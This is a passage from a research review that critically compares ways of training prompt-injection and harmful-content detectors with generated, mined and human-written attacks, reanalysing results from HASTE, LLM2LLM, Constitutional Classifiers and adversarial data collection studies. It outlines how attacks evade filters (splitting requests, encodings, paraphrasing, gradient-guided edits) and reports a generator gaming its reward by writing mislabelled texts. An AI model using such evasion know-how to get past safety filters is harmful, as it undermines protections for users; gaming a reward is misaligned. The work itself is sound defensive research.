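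*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of synthetic data as its predecessor but changes what the classifier reads. The old system had one classifier for prompts and another for responses, so neither read the whole exchange. The researchers found attacks that split a request into innocent-looking pieces or made the model answer in code. The final system reads prompts and responses together and also uses the model's internal activations. Paid attackers found 1 serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old system. The size of the improvement is uncertain with so few cases, and none of it can be credited to better training texts. Some misses happen because the classifier doesn't have access to the relevant information, and neither generated nor mined data will fix those.

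Anthropic's summary *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* proposes adding targeted examples that show the classifier the boundary between allowed and disallowed content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter built partly on that idea. Its developers finalized the constitution before generating any texts, then used it to write harmless texts that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones but differ in intent.

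Labels can also come from code. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes training data for sorting Portuguese legal communications. A program first draws a specification, such as the type of act and its deadline, and fixed rules derive every label from it before the text is generated. This prevents inconsistent labels, but someone still has to check that the text matches its specification. The developers also kept near-duplicates out of the test by splitting the source material into training and test parts that share no items or paraphrases.

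### Writing from the classifier's errors

In generation from errors, a language model writes variations on texts the classifier got wrong. Wang, Zhou and Sachan (2023), in *Let's Synthesize Step by Step*, first had GPT-3.5 write a seed dataset from a task description. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on it and tested the model on real labelled examples. For each example DistilBERT got wrong, GPT-3.5 wrote a similar one with the same label. They added these to the training data and retrained DistilBERT from its original state, usually for two rounds.

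Their reasoning is that generated data has a different distribution from real data, and that errors on real examples reveal what is missing. Let Q be the distribution of the seed data, D that of real data, A that of the added texts, and p the share of added texts in the mix. The goal is

$$pA + (1-p)Q = D$$

For the combined data to match the distribution of real attacks, D, the added texts must have the distribution A = (D − (1−p)Q)/p, where Q is the distribution of the seed attacks and p is the share of the combined data that is added. Since A cannot be negative, (1−p)Q must not exceed D for any type of text. Suppose role play makes up 40% of the seed attacks but only 10% of real ones. Then 1−p can be at most 0.25, so the added texts must outnumber the seed attacks by at least three to one. Correcting an overrepresented type this way takes many more added texts than filling in an underrepresented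 one.

The table shows accuracy on three of the four tasks. In QNLI, the classifier judges whether a passage answers a question, and in RTE, it judges whether one text follows from another.

| Training data | Film reviews | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from task descriptions | 84.3% | 71.2% | 59.9% |
| Generated from all real examples | 87.9% | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Generated from errors | 89.0% | 79.9% | 73.3% |
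| Human-labelled | 87.9% | 88.1% | 58.1% |

The middle two rows come closest to isolating the value of targeting errors. Including the fourth task, question answering, the average gain was 2.7 points, but about two thirds of that came from RTE. On the other measures, the gain was between 0.9 and 1.6 points. The 15.17% improvement over human-labelled data reported in the abstract is for RTE alone, which had only 2,500 human-labelled examples. On average, human-labelled data did slightly better.

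The method also needs more labelled data than it first appears to. Wang and colleagues describe the set of real examples as small, but in their experiments they searched each dataset's original training data for errors. For QNLI, that meant about 105,000 labelled examples, and training on those directly gave better results.

The new texts were close in meaning to the errors but mostly worded differently, so the method adds variety mainly around weaknesses that the real examples have already exposed. The language model was supposed to preserve the label, but Wang and colleagues report no separate check that it did. Texts based on one classifier's errors also helped another classifier, which had been trained on different generated film reviews. Its accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.5% with these texts, and to 87.4% with texts based on its own errors. Both classifiers had learned from synthetic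 reviews, so they probably had similar gaps.

Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2LLM*, looked for errors in the seed data itself, which avoids the need for a second labelled set. They trained Llama-2-7B, a mid-sized language model, on a few dozen examples and tested it on those same examples. For each one it still got wrong, GPT-3.5 wrote one new example. They then retrained the model from scratch and repeated this for ten rounds. The main extra cost is all the retraining. They compared the method with EDA, with paraphrases of every seed text, and with a similar number of additional human-labelled examples:

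| Training data | Voice commands | Question types | Film reviews | Legal rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data only | 60.1% | 26.2% | 52.9% | 28.8% |
| With EDA | 91.4% | 72.4% | 63.2% | 62.2% |
| With paraphrases | 89.9% | 32.8% | 88.1% | 63.4% |
| With more human-labelled data | 89.0% | 89.2% | 72.9% | 37.1% |
| With LLM2LLM | 92.1% | 78.8% | 92.7% | 64.5% |

LLM2LLM beat EDA and paraphrasing on all four tasks and on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Its lead over the better of the two ranged from 0.7 to 6.4 points. Its gains over the seed data alone were much larger, but they are weak evidence for the method because almost any added data helps a model trained on so few examples. On the question-type task, increasing the human-labelled examples from 60 to 90 raised accuracy from 26.2% to 80.8%, slightly more than LLM2LLM did. With all 45,000 human-labelled legal examples, LLM2LLM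 added only 0.2 points.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether repeating the process mattered. On GSM8K, 471 examples generated over ten rounds gave 23.7% accuracy, while 490 generated at once gave 16.3%. For legal rulings, the accuracies were 64.5% and 59.9%. This is good evidence that generating examples from each new model's errors works better than generating a larger batch from the first model's errors. Retraining from scratch also beat continuing from the previous round's model by 9 points on GSM8K, but the continued model had about half as many generated examples.

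The pipeline used only the original seed examples as sources, because some of GPT-3.5's examples contained logical errors that could spread if new examples were generated from them. When generated examples were also allowed as sources, the pipeline produced 4,302 examples and accuracy on GSM8K fell to 18.3%. The restriction also slows the dataset's growth. With n seed examples and a constant error rate p, the dataset reaches n(1+jp) examples after j rounds, instead of n(1+p)^j. Starting from 100 examples with a 50% error rate, ten rounds give 600 examples with the restriction and about 5,770 without it.

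### Imitating human attacks

A generator can also learn from attacks people have already written. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) mainly used a dataset in which people tried to fool a model about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The dataset has three rounds, each aimed at a new model. Sinha and colleagues trained a generator on about 16,900 examples from the first round, used its output to train a classifier, and tested the classifier on all three rounds.

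In direct imitation, the generator receives the first sentence and the intended label and learns to reproduce the human-written attack. A second version adds a small classifier that steers each word towards the intended label. Both versions were compared with TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which replace the words that matter most to a classifier's prediction.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
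|---|---|---|---|
| Original data and round 1 attacks | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| With TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| With BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| With direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| With steered imitation | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Imitation clearly helped on the later rounds, but word replacement did not. The human attacks seem to be the reason, because a steered generator trained on ordinary sentence pairs reached only about 34% on those rounds. The classifier was still weak, since guessing among three labels gives about 33%. On a hate-speech dataset, steered imitation improved results on later rounds by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly as much as results varied between training runs. Nobody made new attacks against the retrained classifiers.

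Sinha and colleagues read 100 texts from each of three methods and found that the labels were correct for 78% of the steered imitations, 51% of the TextFooler texts and only 39% of the direct imitations. Direct imitation nevertheless improved the classifier much more than TextFooler did. They could not explain this, and relying on it in a harmful-text filter would be risky. Correctly labelled TextFooler texts fooled classifiers at least 94% of the time, more often than the imitations did, so how often a text fools a classifier is a poor measure of its value for training.

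Collecting the human attacks takes the most work. About 1,000 were enough to improve accuracy on both later rounds, but 500 were not. The steered generator mostly recombined phrases from attacks it was given, so the variety of its output depends on how varied those attacks are.

### Optimising against the classifier

The most direct form of feedback is the gradient of the classifier's loss. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used it to choose single-character changes. If J is the loss and x_a and x_b are the inputs that represent characters a and b at one position, replacing a with b changes the loss by approximately

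$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_a}$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every possible replacement. Without gradients, testing every single-character replacement in a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet would take 13,800 separate evaluations. The method is therefore fast enough to use during training, but it requires access to the classifier's parameters.

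Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a news-topic classifier on edited texts, then attacked it with a more thorough search for the same kind of edit. The attack succeeded 98% of the time against the ordinary classifier, 96% after training on random edits, and 69% after training on gradient-guided edits. Gradient feedback made the training texts much more useful here, though only against an attack they closely resembled.

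The edits rarely changed the meaning. When people classified the texts, their median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%. Replacing whole words was more likely to change the meaning, so for a classifier of film reviews Ebrahimi and colleagues required replacements to be similar words of the same part of speech. These rules kept the labels reliable but yielded only 41 usable examples, or 2% of the test reviews the classifier had got right.

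Reinforcement learning can train a generator to write entirely new texts. Ilin and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter generator based on the loss of a 300-million-parameter classifier. They compared each reward with the average for its batch and penalised the generator for moving too far from its previous version. With less constrained algorithms, the generator soon collapsed into repetitive text. Training a large generator also takes far more compute than prompting one.

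This reward also led the generator to write mislabelled texts. If the prompt asks for a safe text and the generator writes an obvious attack that scores 0.98, it gets the same reward as for a genuine attack that scores 0.02, and the obvious attack is much easier to write. After two cycles, the area under the precision-recall curve on ToxicChat had fallen to 0.69, from 0.74 before any of these generated texts were used, so resetting the threshold would not have repaired the damage. A separate judge could withhold the reward when a text doesn't match its label, but the generator might then learn to fool the judge.

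### Where generation ends and mining begins

"Mined" and "generated" are best seen as two ends of a scale, because a pipeline can generate candidates and then mine them. HASTE, for example, keeps the generated prompts that its detector misses. Even a generator that receives no feedback can supply hard negatives if the developer scores its output and discards the easy texts.

The cost of finding an attack that the classifier misses is the price of one text divided by the classifier's miss rate. At half a cent per text, that is about 5 cents when the miss rate is 10% and $2.50 when it is 0.2%, excluding the cost of checking labels. Sending the classifier's errors back to the generator can reduce this cost by raising the miss rate, but it is worthwhile only if the texts remain varied and correctly labelled. A fair test of feedback would use the same language model and number of texts, and change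 only whether the generator receives the classifier's errors.

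## Does mining beat generation when both run in the same pipeline?

The HASTE experiment comes close to testing this. The same language model wrote every attack, and the main difference was whether it was given attacks the detector had missed. Mining made the new attacks much more evasive. After retraining, however, the detectors trained with mining were no better than those trained on paraphrased attacks without mining, and most of the improvement came from blocking fewer harmless prompts.

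### The nine configurations

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o write each new attack from five examples, with instructions to adopt various roles and styles. They varied the source of the examples. In the 5:0 setting, all five came from the 3,500 seed attacks, so the prompt contained no information about the detector's errors. In the 3:2 setting, three were seeds and two were attacks the detector had missed in the previous round. In the 0:5 setting, all five were missed attacks.

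These ratios apply to the examples in GPT-4o's prompt when it generates text. How much seed and mined data the detector trains on is a separate choice.

The experiment paired each example ratio with three treatments of the finished prompts: no edits, paraphrasing by a small model, and "all edits", which combined paraphrasing with random changes to capitals, spacing and punctuation and with wrappers such as Markdown. This gave nine configurations, each with 500 generated prompts per run.

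Chen and colleagues added as many harmless prompts as there were attacks. When they edited the attacks, they edited the harmless prompts too, so that the detector would not learn to treat odd formatting as a sign of an attack. They used 80% of the combined data for training and 20% for testing. The detector was a published model from the security company Protect AI, based on DeBERTa-v3, a small language model often used for classification.

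They measured the frozen detector's accuracy on the newly generated data, where lower accuracy means more evasive prompts. They also measured the retrained detector's accuracy on the held-out test, which includes attacks from the 1,000 set aside at the start. The original detector scored 95.91% on the generated data and 82.12% on the held-out test.

| Example ratio (seed:mined) | Edits | Frozen detector, round 1 | Frozen detector, round 10 | Held-out test, retrained at round 5 | Held-out test, retrained at round 10 |
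|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:0 | None | 95.68% | 93.49% | 81.06% | 92.80% |
| 5:0 | Paraphrase | 67.44% | 66.16% | 93.94% | 94.14% |
| 5:0 | All | 71.79% | 71.81% | 92.22% | 93.13% |
| 3:2 | None | 81.62% | 83.54% | 92.82% | 93.74% |
| 3:2 | Paraphrase | 57.74% | 57.18% | 93.94% | 93.84% |
| 3:2 | All | 71.29% | 70.47% | 93.74% | 94.44% |
| 0:5 | None | 58.60% | 55.21% | 93.62% | 93.96% |
| 0:5 | Paraphrase | 37.00% | 31.76% | 93.23% | 94.24% |
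| 0:5 | All | 60.98% | 61.35% | 92.93% | 93.03% |

### Evasion of the frozen detector

With seed examples only, the first round of new attacks was about as easy to detect as the original attacks. Using only mined examples lowered accuracy to 58.60%, and paraphrasing those attacks lowered it further to 37.00%. Adding all the edits was less effective than paraphrasing alone.

The 3:2 result is close to what simple averaging predicts. Suppose each new attack takes after one of its five examples, picked at random. Then 60% of the attacks should be as detectable as those from the 5:0 setting and 40% as detectable as those from the 0:5 setting:

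$$0.6 \times 95.68 + 0.4 \times 58.60 = 80.8$$

The measured figure was 81.62%. For paraphrased attacks, the same calculation gives 55.3%, compared with a measured 57.74%. Showing the generator both kinds of example therefore produced no extra evasion in the first round. By round 10 it produced less evasion than averaging predicts, since the detector scored 83.54% on the unedited 3:2 attacks instead of the predicted 78.2%.

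Almost all of the drop came in the first round. The published figures slightly understate later changes because each one seems to average all the rounds so far. For paraphrased attacks without mining, Chen and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals at rounds 2 and 5 whose widths imply about 1,200 and 3,000 test prompts, which is consistent with adding 600 prompts per round. If the other configurations worked the same way, accuracy in round 10 alone was about 29.5% for mining with paraphrasing (published as 31.76%) and about 91.6% for plain generation (published as 93.49%).

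#### What the accuracy covers

It is unclear whether the frozen detector's accuracy includes harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues describe the data as half malicious and half harmless. In their abstract, however, they report that mining reduced the detection of *malicious* prompts by "approximately 64%", which matches the fall from 95.91% to 31.76%. (That is a fall of 64 percentage points. In relative terms it is 67%.)

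Neither interpretation fits all the results. If half the prompts are harmless, an accuracy of 31.76% means the detector blocks at least 36% of the harmless ones, even if it misses every attack. Edited prompts might well have this effect. When Chen and colleagues applied all the edits to the held-out test, the original detector classified only 27.6% of the harmless prompts correctly, but still caught between 92% and 98% of each type of attack. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, found a similar weakness in the same detector, which correctly classified 8% of 50 harmless prompts written in encodings such as binary.

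But a starting accuracy of 95.91% is hard to explain on a balanced test. On the unedited held-out test, the original detector got 70.4% of harmless prompts right. With harmless prompts like those, it could score at most about 85% on a balanced test, even if it caught every attack.

Some of the apparent evasion in the edited configurations may therefore be harmless prompts that the detector wrongly blocked. The unedited configurations are better evidence because mining did not change their harmless prompts, so the difference between 95.68% and 58.60% almost certainly comes from the generated attacks.

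Even there, some of the "attacks" may have been harmless. Suppose the accuracy covers attacks only, so the detector accepted about 4% of the prompts from plain generation. If half of those were harmless texts the judge had failed to remove, half of the examples for the next round of mining would be harmless too. GPT-4o would imitate them, the detector would correctly accept the results, and HASTE would count them as evasive attacks. This probably did not happen much. Training on many such texts should have taught the detector to block harmless prompts, but the detectors trained with mining blocked far fewer harmless prompts than the original did.

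### Accuracy after retraining

At round 5, mined examples raised the detector to 93.62%, while plain generation left it at 81.06%, slightly worse than before any retraining. This is the best evidence for mining, but paraphrasing without mining did slightly better, at 93.94%. By round 10, plain generation had caught up, and all nine configurations were between 92.80% and 94.44%.

When the attacks were paraphrased or fully edited, mining made almost no difference. Averaged over these two treatments, the 5:0 and 0:5 settings had exactly the same accuracy, about 93.1% at round 5 and 93.6% at round 10. The 3:2 setting averaged 0.8 points higher at round 5 and 0.5 points higher at round 10.

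#### Sampling error

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy s measured on n independent texts as

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

and the 95% confidence interval as s ± 1.96 SE. Chen and colleagues set aside 1,000 attacks, so a balanced test would have about 2,000 texts. Their results suggest a smaller number. All twelve accuracies for the edited configurations are whole-number fractions of 990 (94.44%, for example, is 935/990), which would be a remarkable coincidence if the test had some other size.

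With 990 texts and an accuracy of 93.7%, the average at round 10, the standard error is 0.77 points and the confidence interval is ±1.5 points. To compare two detectors, Miller recommends looking at both results for each text, because detectors tend to find the same texts difficult. If r is the correlation between their results, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

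The confidence interval for a difference is then ±2.1 points with no correlation and ±1.5 points with a correlation of 0.5. With 2,000 texts, the intervals would be ±1.5 and ±1.1 points. Groups of similar attacks would widen all four intervals, because texts within a group are not independent.

At round 10, the best of the nine configurations beats the worst by 1.64 points. With 990 texts and a correlation of 0.5, nine equally good detectors would differ by about 1.6 points from best to worst on average, purely by chance, so the round 10 results give no good reason to prefer any configuration. This problem is common in evaluating language models. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, warns that a 2-point gap on a few thousand test items is often within the noise.

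Random variation in training adds to the uncertainty. Akhi trained a detector from the same base model, DeBERTa-v3, with three random seeds. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.3 points on a test where 60% of the attacks were of unfamiliar types, but all three runs scored 100% on a test that resembled the training data. HASTE's held-out test is probably somewhere between these two, but Chen and colleagues report one result per configuration, so the variation between their runs is unknown.

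#### The gap at round 5

Sampling error cannot explain the 12.6-point gap between plain generation and mining at round 5. But the gap depends on a single odd result for plain generation. Five rounds of generated attacks lowered accuracy by 1 point, and five more raised it by nearly 12. A bad training run could produce this pattern.

Differences in the amount of training data could also explain the early advantage. Chen and colleagues write in one place that they retrained the detector on the errors they selected, and in another that they retrained it on the generated samples. If they used only the errors, plain generation supplied far fewer missed attacks to train on. Assuming the accuracy covers attacks only, the detector missed about 4% of the plainly generated attacks in the first round, compared with 41% in the 0:5 setting. Editing may also have enlarged the training set, because HASTE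 keeps the original prompts alongside the edited ones. Without the size of each training set, we can't tell how much of the advantage came from better examples and how much from having more of them.

### Most of the gain was on harmless prompts

In the held-out test, the original detector already caught 93% to 98% of each type of attack but blocked nearly 30% of the harmless prompts, so it had much more room to improve on harmless prompts than on attacks. The table shows how often each detector was right about harmless prompts and about role-play attacks, the type the original detector caught most often.

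| Detector | Harmless, unedited | Role play, unedited | Harmless, all edits | Role play, all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4% | 97.6% | 27.6% | 98.4% |
| 5:0, no edits in training | 63.5% | 98.4% | 36.7% | 98.4% |
| 5:0, all edits in training | 87.2% | 98.0% | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| 3:2, with or without edits | 90.3% | 98.0% | 90.3% | 88.2% |
| 0:5, no edits in training | 89.7% | 98.0% | 89.7% | 92.2% |
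| 0:5, all edits in training | 89.7% | 98.0% | 89.7% | 94.5% |

These figures seem to describe the detectors from round 5. The plain-generation detector did worse than the original on harmless prompts and gained at most 5.1 points on any type of attack, too little to produce its overall gain of nearly 11 points at round 10.

Accuracy on unedited harmless prompts improved most in the 3:2 setting, by 19.9 points. If half of the test prompts are harmless, this alone raises overall accuracy by about 10 points, which is nearly all of the 10.7 points that the unedited 3:2 configuration had gained by round 5. In the same setting, detection rose by 6.2 points for obfuscated attacks but by only 0.4 to 1.3 points for the other three types.

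Training on missed attacks probably didn't cause this improvement, because such training raises scores instead of lowering them. Half of HASTE's data is harmless, and HASTE also collects harmless prompts that the detector wrongly blocks. Those prompts are a more plausible source of the gain. It is still unclear why plain generation, which also came with an equal number of harmless prompts, made the detector block more of them.

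The detector may also have learned to recognise where a prompt came from. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) finds that carelessly generated hard negatives often make retrieval models worse, partly because the models learn to spot generated text. In HASTE, GPT-4o wrote the attacks, while the harmless prompts came from an existing collection. A detector could separate the two by style alone, which would improve its results on held-out harmless prompts from the same collection but not on the held-out attacks, which HASTE did not generate. A large gain on harmless prompts and a small one on attacks fits this explanation. But if the detector relied mainly on style, it should have missed more of the unedited held-out attacks, and it did not.

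#### Edited attacks

When Chen and colleagues applied all the edits to the held-out test, several retrained detectors caught fewer attacks than the original. In the 3:2 setting, detection of role-play attacks fell from 98.4% to 88.2%, and detection of the other three types fell by 4.1 to 10.2 percentage points.

The original detector had a high detection rate on edited text because it blocked most prompts, including 72% of the harmless ones, which would make it useless on such text. The retrained detectors are more usable overall, but they catch fewer attacks in edited text. Average accuracy doesn't show this loss, which would disappoint a developer who installed one mainly to catch more attacks.

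These results are mixed on whether mining helps. Among detectors trained on fully edited prompts, the 0:5 detector did slightly better than the 5:0 on harmless prompts and on all four types of attack. The 3:2 detector did worse than the 5:0 on all four types. Some of these differences could come from the threshold rather than a real change in ranking. The area under the precision-recall curve would help to tell the two apart.

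#### Identical rows

Some of the category results cannot be right. On the unedited test, the 3:2 detectors trained with and without edits have identical results in all five categories, and so do the two 0:5 detectors. Each pair must therefore have the same overall accuracy. But at round 5, the 3:2 detectors scored 93.74% overall with edits and 92.82% without, and the 0:5 detectors scored 92.93% with edits and 93.62% without. The overall accuracies also differ within each pair at round 10.

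A copying error is possible, and might also explain why the 0:5 detector that never trained on edited prompts got exactly 89.7% of harmless prompts right whether or not they were edited. The plain-generation detector also trained without edits, but it got only 36.7% of edited harmless prompts right. The category results are therefore not reliable enough to compare mining with and without edits. They still show that the gain was mostly on harmless prompts, because the 5:0 detector trained with edits has the same pattern.

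### How much faster is mining?

Chen and colleagues write that mining removes the need for half the training cycles and cuts the number of rounds by at least 50%, but also that plain generation takes at least five times as many rounds. Halving the number of rounds makes the process twice as fast, not five times as fast.

Chen and colleagues retrained the detectors only after rounds 5 and 10, so their results don't show exactly how many rounds mining saves. Mining reached its level within the first five rounds, and plain generation reached a similar level between rounds 6 and 10. If mining needed all five rounds and plain generation needed six, mining saved only 17% of the rounds. The fivefold figure appears to assume that detectors retrained after one or two rounds of mining would have done as well as those retrained after round 5. Chen and colleagues think this is likely, but they did not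 test it.

Paraphrasing without mining also reached its level by round 5, so mining is not the only way to get this saving. A small paraphrasing model takes little compute to run and doesn't need access to the detector's errors. A developer with a similar detector could sensibly add paraphrases first and then try mining.

### Evasive examples and useful examples

In HASTE, the attacks that best evaded the frozen detector were not the most useful for training. At round 5, mining with paraphrasing reduced the frozen detector's accuracy to 32.91%, and the detector trained on those attacks scored 93.23% on the held-out test. Paraphrasing without mining reduced the frozen detector's accuracy to 65.87%, and the detector trained on those attacks scored 93.94%. The highest score at round 10, 94.44%, came from a configuration with only moderately evasive attacks.

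An example that evades the current detector is useful for training only if what the detector learns from it helps with other texts. An attack can be highly evasive because it exploits a quirk that no real attacker would find, or because its label is wrong. When Ilin and colleagues rewarded a generator for the classifier's loss, it learned to write mislabelled texts. They also found that a poorly trained classifier led the generator to write trivial examples, and that the classifier then overfitted to them.

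Researchers working on image classifiers reached a similar conclusion by training on images with small changes that a program had chosen to cause errors. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) argued against always using the changes with the highest loss. It found that training on the lowest-loss images among those confidently misclassified could make a classifier robust without making it worse on ordinary images. *Fast is better than free* (2020) showed that training on images altered in a single, rough step could protect a classifier against much stronger attacks that take many steps. It concluded that training examples need to cover the whole range of changes available to an attacker, and that strong attacks matter more in testing. Text has no equivalent of a tiny change to every pixel, so these results are only suggestive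 for text filters.

Akhi shows how much coverage can matter in detecting malicious prompts. The detector's training data contained no encoded attacks and none that split an instruction into pieces. Adding 24 such attacks, drawn at random, raised detection of encoded attacks from 23.3% to 96.0% on a new test with unfamiliar encodings. Ranking the attacks by loss would have made little difference, because the original detector missed most encoded attacks. In Akhi's main test, adding 48 or 120 attacks worked no better than adding 24.

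The same 24 attacks cut the detector's accuracy on harmless encoded prompts from 92.0% to 9.3%. The training data contained no harmless encoded text, so the detector learned to treat encoding itself as malicious. Hard negatives of a new kind therefore need harmless counterparts. HASTE supplies these for its edits, but not for any other style or subject the mined attacks share.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* isolates the effect of difficulty better than HASTE does, although it studies a language model's own refusals rather than a separate filter. The researchers trained one copy of each model on the hardest half of a pool of attacks and another on a random half, with the same safe response for each attack. Both copies also trained on harmless prompts that resembled attacks. The table shows results on the main benchmark.

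| Model and attacks used | Successful attacks | Refused harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hardest half | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, random half | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, hardest half | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, random half | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Harder examples reduced successful attacks by about 3 percentage points but increased refusals of harmless look-alikes by 14 to 19 points. The models became more cautious without clearly getting better at telling attacks from harmless prompts. If a text filter behaves the same way, a developer who measures only missed attacks will overestimate the value of mining.

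### Was the held-out test too easy?

Chen and colleagues reasonably defend mining by suggesting that the held-out test may be too easy to show the extra robustness that detectors gain from training on more evasive attacks. The original detector already caught about 95% of the held-out attacks, so even a perfect detector could improve on it by only about 5 percentage points.

They also argue that robustness is probably more durable in a detector that recovers to 93.96% accuracy after exposure to attacks that cut accuracy to about 31%. But those two figures come from different configurations. Mining without edits produced the 93.96%, and its attacks reduced accuracy only to 55.21%. The detector trained on the most evasive attacks scored 94.24%. The larger problem is that accuracy on an easy test doesn't show whether a detector can handle the difficult attacks it trained on, let alone new ones.

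The prompts HASTE has already generated would allow a better test. Chen and colleagues could take attacks from all nine configurations, have people check the labels, remove near-duplicates of the training data, and run every retrained detector on all of them. If mining makes detectors more robust, those trained with it should catch most of the paraphrased attacks from the 5:0 setting, and the detector trained on those paraphrases should miss many of the mined attacks. They could also mine each retrained detector again with the same budget and count how many new attacks get through. Both tests should include harmless prompts in the same styles, since a detector that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

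## What do experiments with human adversaries show?

In experiments older than HASTE, people tried to fool a classifier, and retraining consistently made it harder to fool. The HASTE results do not show whether the retrained detectors were harder to attack. The older experiments differ on whether retraining also improved the classifier's performance on ordinary text, and one suggests that the texts that fool a classifier are not the best ones to train on.

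### How people collect a classifier's errors

In dynamic adversarial data collection, a person writes a text with a known label, sees the current classifier's prediction, and revises the text until the classifier gets it wrong. Other people check the label before the developers retrain the classifier. Like mining, this method searches for errors, but it has no fixed candidate pool, so people can try anything they think of, including attacks unlike any in the seed data.

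Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, applied the method to a filter for offensive language. They asked crowd workers for messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger, and gave them two tries to get each one past the filter. The researchers collected 1,000 messages in each of three rounds. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original filter and the latest one. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to get past a filter.

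Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used the method on a larger scale in *Adversarial NLI* to build the dataset that Sinha and colleagues later imitated. The task, natural language inference (NLI), is to decide how a hypothesis relates to a premise. Writers received a passage as the premise and a target label, and had five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds to write a hypothesis that the model would misclassify. If the model got a hypothesis wrong, two other people checked the label and a third settled any disagreement.

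The checkers rejected many of the apparent errors. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of hypotheses, but the checkers confirmed errors on only 18.3%, or 62% of the apparent errors. In the second round, against a better model, the figures were 16.6% and 8.1%, so only 49% of the apparent errors were confirmed. This drop would be expected if genuine errors became rarer but bad labels did not. Nie and colleagues also trained models on equal amounts of confirmed and unconfirmed errors. The confirmed errors were much more useful, and in the later rounds models trained on the unconfirmed ones performed at chance.

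Annotators can find it just as hard to agree on labels for harmful text. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, had 20 trained annotators attack a hate-speech classifier over four rounds of about 10,000 texts each. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth. By then the annotators were basing their texts on real hateful posts, and more of the hate was implicit.

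### Are retrained classifiers harder to fool?

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how long an attack takes. Their classifier read a short passage of fan fiction and a proposed next sentence, and had to reject the sentence if it introduced an injury. They trained it on three kinds of attack in turn: texts that contractors wrote by hand, paraphrases of those texts by GPT-3, and texts that contractors rewrote using a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

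The table compares the first and last classifiers that people attacked in each study.

| Study | Measure | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues | Points per worker, out of 5 | 4.56 | 1.6 |
| Nie and colleagues | Hypotheses confirmed as errors | 18.3% | 8.6% |
| Vidgen and colleagues | Texts that fooled the classifier | 54.7% | 27.7% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Minutes per successful attack, with the tool | 13 | 26 |
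| Ziegler and colleagues | Minutes per successful attack, without it | 20 | 44 |

Some of these changes have other causes. Nie and colleagues switched from BERT to RoBERTa, a stronger language model, after the first round. RoBERTa got 47.6% of the first round's test right without any adversarial training. Vidgen's annotators, on the other hand, became more skilled with practice, so the fall in their success rate probably understates how much the classifier improved.

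The experiment on injuries is more convincing. For the attacks with the tool, Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned contractors to classifiers each day and did not tell them which one they had. Each adversarial text replaced an ordinary one, so every classifier trained on 166,210 texts. The doubling therefore came from the kind of training data, not the amount. Adversarial texts made up only about 11% of the final training set.

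Dinan's third round also allows a direct comparison, because both filters scored the same messages. The retrained filter blocked 81% of the workers' attempts, and the original blocked 17%.

All of these classifiers could still be fooled, sometimes just by a new type of attack. After three rounds, Dinan and colleagues let workers attack the filter with replies in a conversation instead of single messages, and workers' scores rose from 1.6 back to 2.89. A reply such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless or cruel depending on the question before it, but the filter had learned to classify each message on its own. More single-message attacks would not have supplied the missing context. A new classifier trained on the conversational replies reached an F1 of 66.4% with the conversation as input and 59.0% without it.

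Attacks on the final injury classifier were also milder. In one attack on the original classifier, a character had lost a hand, while the worst of ten sampled attacks on the final one only implied that a character's father had died. This may be a real improvement, since the classifier now catches the obvious cases, but it also means people were increasingly attacking it with borderline texts. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they could still find attacks with direct injuries. The contractors' time of 26 minutes therefore depended on the contractors as well as the classifier.

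### What happens on ordinary text?

Dinan's comparison with ordinary data shows how training on attacks can hurt a filter's performance. The table gives F1 for offensive messages. The original filter scores zero on the adversarial test because workers submitted only messages it missed.

| Test | Original filter | With 3,000 ordinary messages | With 3,000 adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial messages | 0% | 41.8% | 67.6% |
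| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1% | 88.0% | 83.7% |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3% | 82.1% | 78.0% |

Adversarial training helped a lot against adversarial messages but did worse than ordinary training on everything else. On Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%, so the filter wrongly flagged nearly two and a half times as many harmless comments. Dinan and colleagues tuned the threshold on adversarial data, which could explain some of this change.

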